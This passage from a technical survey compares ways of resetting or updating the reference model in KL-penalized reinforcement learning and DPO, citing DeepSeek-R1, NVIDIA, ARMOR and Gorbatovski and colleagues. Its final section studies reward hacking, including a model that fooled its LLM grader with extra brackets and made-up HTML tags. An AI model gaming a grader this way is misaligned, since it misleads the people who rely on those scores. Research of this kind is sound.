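Ackermann and colleagues think that resets lead the policy to places where the reward model is more accurate. Early in each round, the reward rose quickly and the gradient was large. Later, the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank, and small random changes to the policy's parameters reduced the reward less. The reward model's errors on the policy's own summaries also shrank. They argue that true quality seldom differs sharply between similar answers, so a narrow peak in the reward model's score is probably a mistake, and that long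 rounds steer the policy toward broader peaks. Consistent with this, longer intervals between resets generally worked better. However, their supporting proof assumes that outputs vary continuously, whereas text is discrete.

The equivalence might also fail because of how the penalty was estimated. It holds for the intended KL divergence, but the loss in the experiments used the training library's standard estimate of the penalty. If that was GRPO's usual estimate, its average gradient is that of the reversed divergence, for which two rounds are not equivalent to one round at half the $\beta$. In the running example, two rounds with the reversed penalty at $\beta = 0.5$ end at (0.08, 0.50, 0.42), while one round at 0.25 ends at (0.12, 0.40, 0.48). The runs may therefore have had different targets, though that alone wouldn't explain why the gold model rated the runs with resets higher.

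Resets were much less impressive on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preferences and judged the results, and the researchers stopped each run early according to its win rate during training:

| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty, with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
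| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Resets beat the fixed reference at only one size, by half a point. Early stopping may have cut off the long rounds that resets seem to need. The best method, gradient regularization, penalizes large gradients directly and uses no reference model. Its success supports the idea that broad peaks matter and suggests that resets find them indirectly.

### Long runs on checkable tasks

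Developers of reasoning models adopted resets because a useful policy moves far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and a fixed reference model keeps pulling it back.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason from rule-based rewards for correct and properly formatted answers. Its developers set $\beta$ to 0.001 and reset the reference model to the latest policy every 400 steps, to balance exploration against stability. Training lasted 10,400 steps, or 26 rounds. If each round had reached its optimum, the final policy would match one trained against the original model at a $\beta$ of about 0.00004, but 400 steps were probably too few to reach it. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers also used resets in the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1. They do not report a run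 without resets, so the resets' contribution is unknown.

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from NVIDIA, comes closer to comparing training with and without a reset. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following, with $\beta$ at 0.0001. Scores on a set of programming problems dropped sharply when they extended the first run without resetting the reference model, but validation scores kept improving when they reset it and continued with the same settings. They reset it again in later runs whenever progress stalled or scores fell.

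But each of these resets also cleared the running averages of past gradients that the optimizer, AdamW, keeps. Clearing them could stabilize training on its own. The later runs also changed the training data, the reward or the number of answers per prompt, so the final gains are weak evidence about the effect of resets in particular.

NVIDIA's explanation is that the KL term comes to dominate the loss as the policy moves away from the reference model. The survey's formula makes this less obvious. At $\beta = 0.0001$, the penalty's weight on a token reaches 1, the size of a typical GRPO advantage, only if the policy is about 10,000 times less likely than the reference model to produce that token. But the advantages partly cancel across answers, and the penalty always pulls the policy toward the same model, so a small weight may still add up. Ackermann and colleagues object that a smaller $\beta$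 would solve the problem if the penalty's size were the cause. Their evidence comes from summarization with a learned reward model, so NVIDIA's explanation could still be right for long reasoning on checkable tasks.

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of reference model matters even with a checkable reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, which has no KL penalty. After 140 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 began to fall although the training reward kept rising. They then restarted from the best checkpoint with various KL penalties. Penalizing divergence from the original base model made performance deteriorate rapidly. With the best checkpoint as the reference model, a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of up to 0.1 only delayed the decline, and a $\beta$ of 1 prevented it but also stopped further learning.

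Their own method has no KL penalty and instead uses the reference model to write one correct answer for each group. It also optimizes a blend of the policy and the reference model instead of the policy alone. The added answer raises the group average, which serves as the baseline. If three of the policy's own 15 answers are correct, for example, the baseline rises from 0.20 to 0.25. Average accuracy on three sets of math problems rose from 40.6% at the earlier peak to 45.8%, although the researchers chose the checkpoints by their scores on one of those sets.

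Resetting this reference model every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher peak performance than never resetting it. Huang and colleagues also tried starting the method from step 200, after performance had already fallen. It recovered much of the loss but peaked markedly lower than when started from step 140. A reset keeps later training close to the current policy, so it makes sense only if that policy is worth staying close to.

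### Updating the reference model in DPO

Liu and colleagues pointed out in their study of reference models that staying close to the starting model can limit DPO's performance. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, updated the reference model during training. Their "hard" update copies the policy into the reference model at fixed intervals. Their "soft" update blends the two after every step:

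$$\theta_\rho \leftarrow a\,\theta + (1-a)\,\theta_\rho$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta_\rho$ are the parameters of the policy and the reference model, and $a$ is the policy's share.

A hard update returns DPO's factor to ½ on every pair, so pairs that had almost stopped contributing do so at half strength again. When raters disagree, repeated updates also move the point where the pushes balance. In the example where 60% of raters prefer answer $a$, its final probability at $\beta = 1$ rises from 0.39 after one round to 0.59 after three and 0.68 after four. Each round counts the same raters again, so by the fourth round the probability of $a$ exceeds the share of raters who prefer it.

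With the soft update at $a = 0.8$, the value used for the Llama models, the original model's share of the reference parameters falls below 1% after three steps. The reference model is then almost identical to the policy, so the factor stays near ½, and only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far the policy can move. Rafailov and colleagues had found that DPO without its factor could make a model degenerate, so training with this update presumably has to stop before that happens.

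It nevertheless worked well on AlpacaEval 2. The scores correct for answer length, and IPO is a relative of DPO that trains the gap between two answers toward a fixed target:

| Model | Method | Fixed reference | Soft update | Hard update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
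| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | DPO | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | IPO | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | KTO | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-reference scores from an earlier paper and copied its setup, so small differences in setup may account for some of the gap. When GPT-4 compared Pythia models directly, DPO with reference updates won more often than it lost in eight of twelve settings.

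They also varied $\beta$ and measured how far each model had moved from the original. Among models that had moved far, those trained with an updated reference were rated higher than those trained with a fixed one on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. Lowering $\beta$ alone did not produce this improvement. They explain that DPO's loss flattens as training proceeds, so once preferred answers begin to lose probability, the decline is hard to reverse. Updating the reference model restores the curvature. In a small artificial problem, ordinary DPO moved probability to answers outside the dataset, while the version with an updated reference moved it to the preferred answers.

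On the summarization task, Ackermann and colleagues saw almost no benefit:

| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9 | 68.0 | 48.5 | 71.6 |
| DPO, with updates | 45.5 | 66.6 | 49.7 | 73.4 |

They speculate that DPO gains little from resets because it has no separate reward model with mistaken peaks to avoid. That would explain the results in their own table but not the nine-point gain on AlpacaEval 2. The two teams used different tasks, models and judges, and neither explanation accounts for both results.

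### Losing the tie to the original model

The obvious objection to resets is that the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable. After each reset, the penalty measures distance from the current policy, so earlier drift no longer counts. If the policy has begun to exploit an error in the reward model, the penalty in the next round discourages it from unlearning the exploit.

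The equivalence shows how quickly this can go wrong. Take the earlier nonsense answer, which the original model writes once in a million attempts, but suppose the reward model scores it 3 instead of 10. At $\beta = 0.5$, its probability at the end of each round would be:

| Round | Probability of nonsense |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 4 | 98% |

A developer who inspected samples after the first round would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

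Real policies do find such errors when trained without a penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, with its answers graded by another language model that was given the correct solution. Without any penalty, the trained model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. A smaller model trained the same way learned to exploit the grader by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The larger model reached 55.5% with a fixed KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization, so penalizing movement away from the original model is not the only possible protection. Ackermann and colleagues did not test resets on this task.

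Their summarization results count against the objection, since the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers during each round, and the gains also appeared in the gold model's scores. But that reward model was trained on more than 278,000 consistent labels, an unusually favorable setting. The AlpacaFarm experiments included weaker reward models. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers ran the whole process three times, starting from the initial fine-tuning. Resets did better than a fixed reference in the run with the most accurate reward model (42.4% against 38.5%) and worse in the other two (27.1% against 27.6%, and 22.3% against 25.1%). This pattern fits the objection, though three runs are few.

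DeepSeek's developers also limited their use of learned rewards in the second reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1. They used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer use could lead the model to exploit the reward model. Another safeguard is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and update the reward model during training. The region where the reward model is reliable would then move with the reference model, but Ackermann and colleagues note that this approach can be costly.
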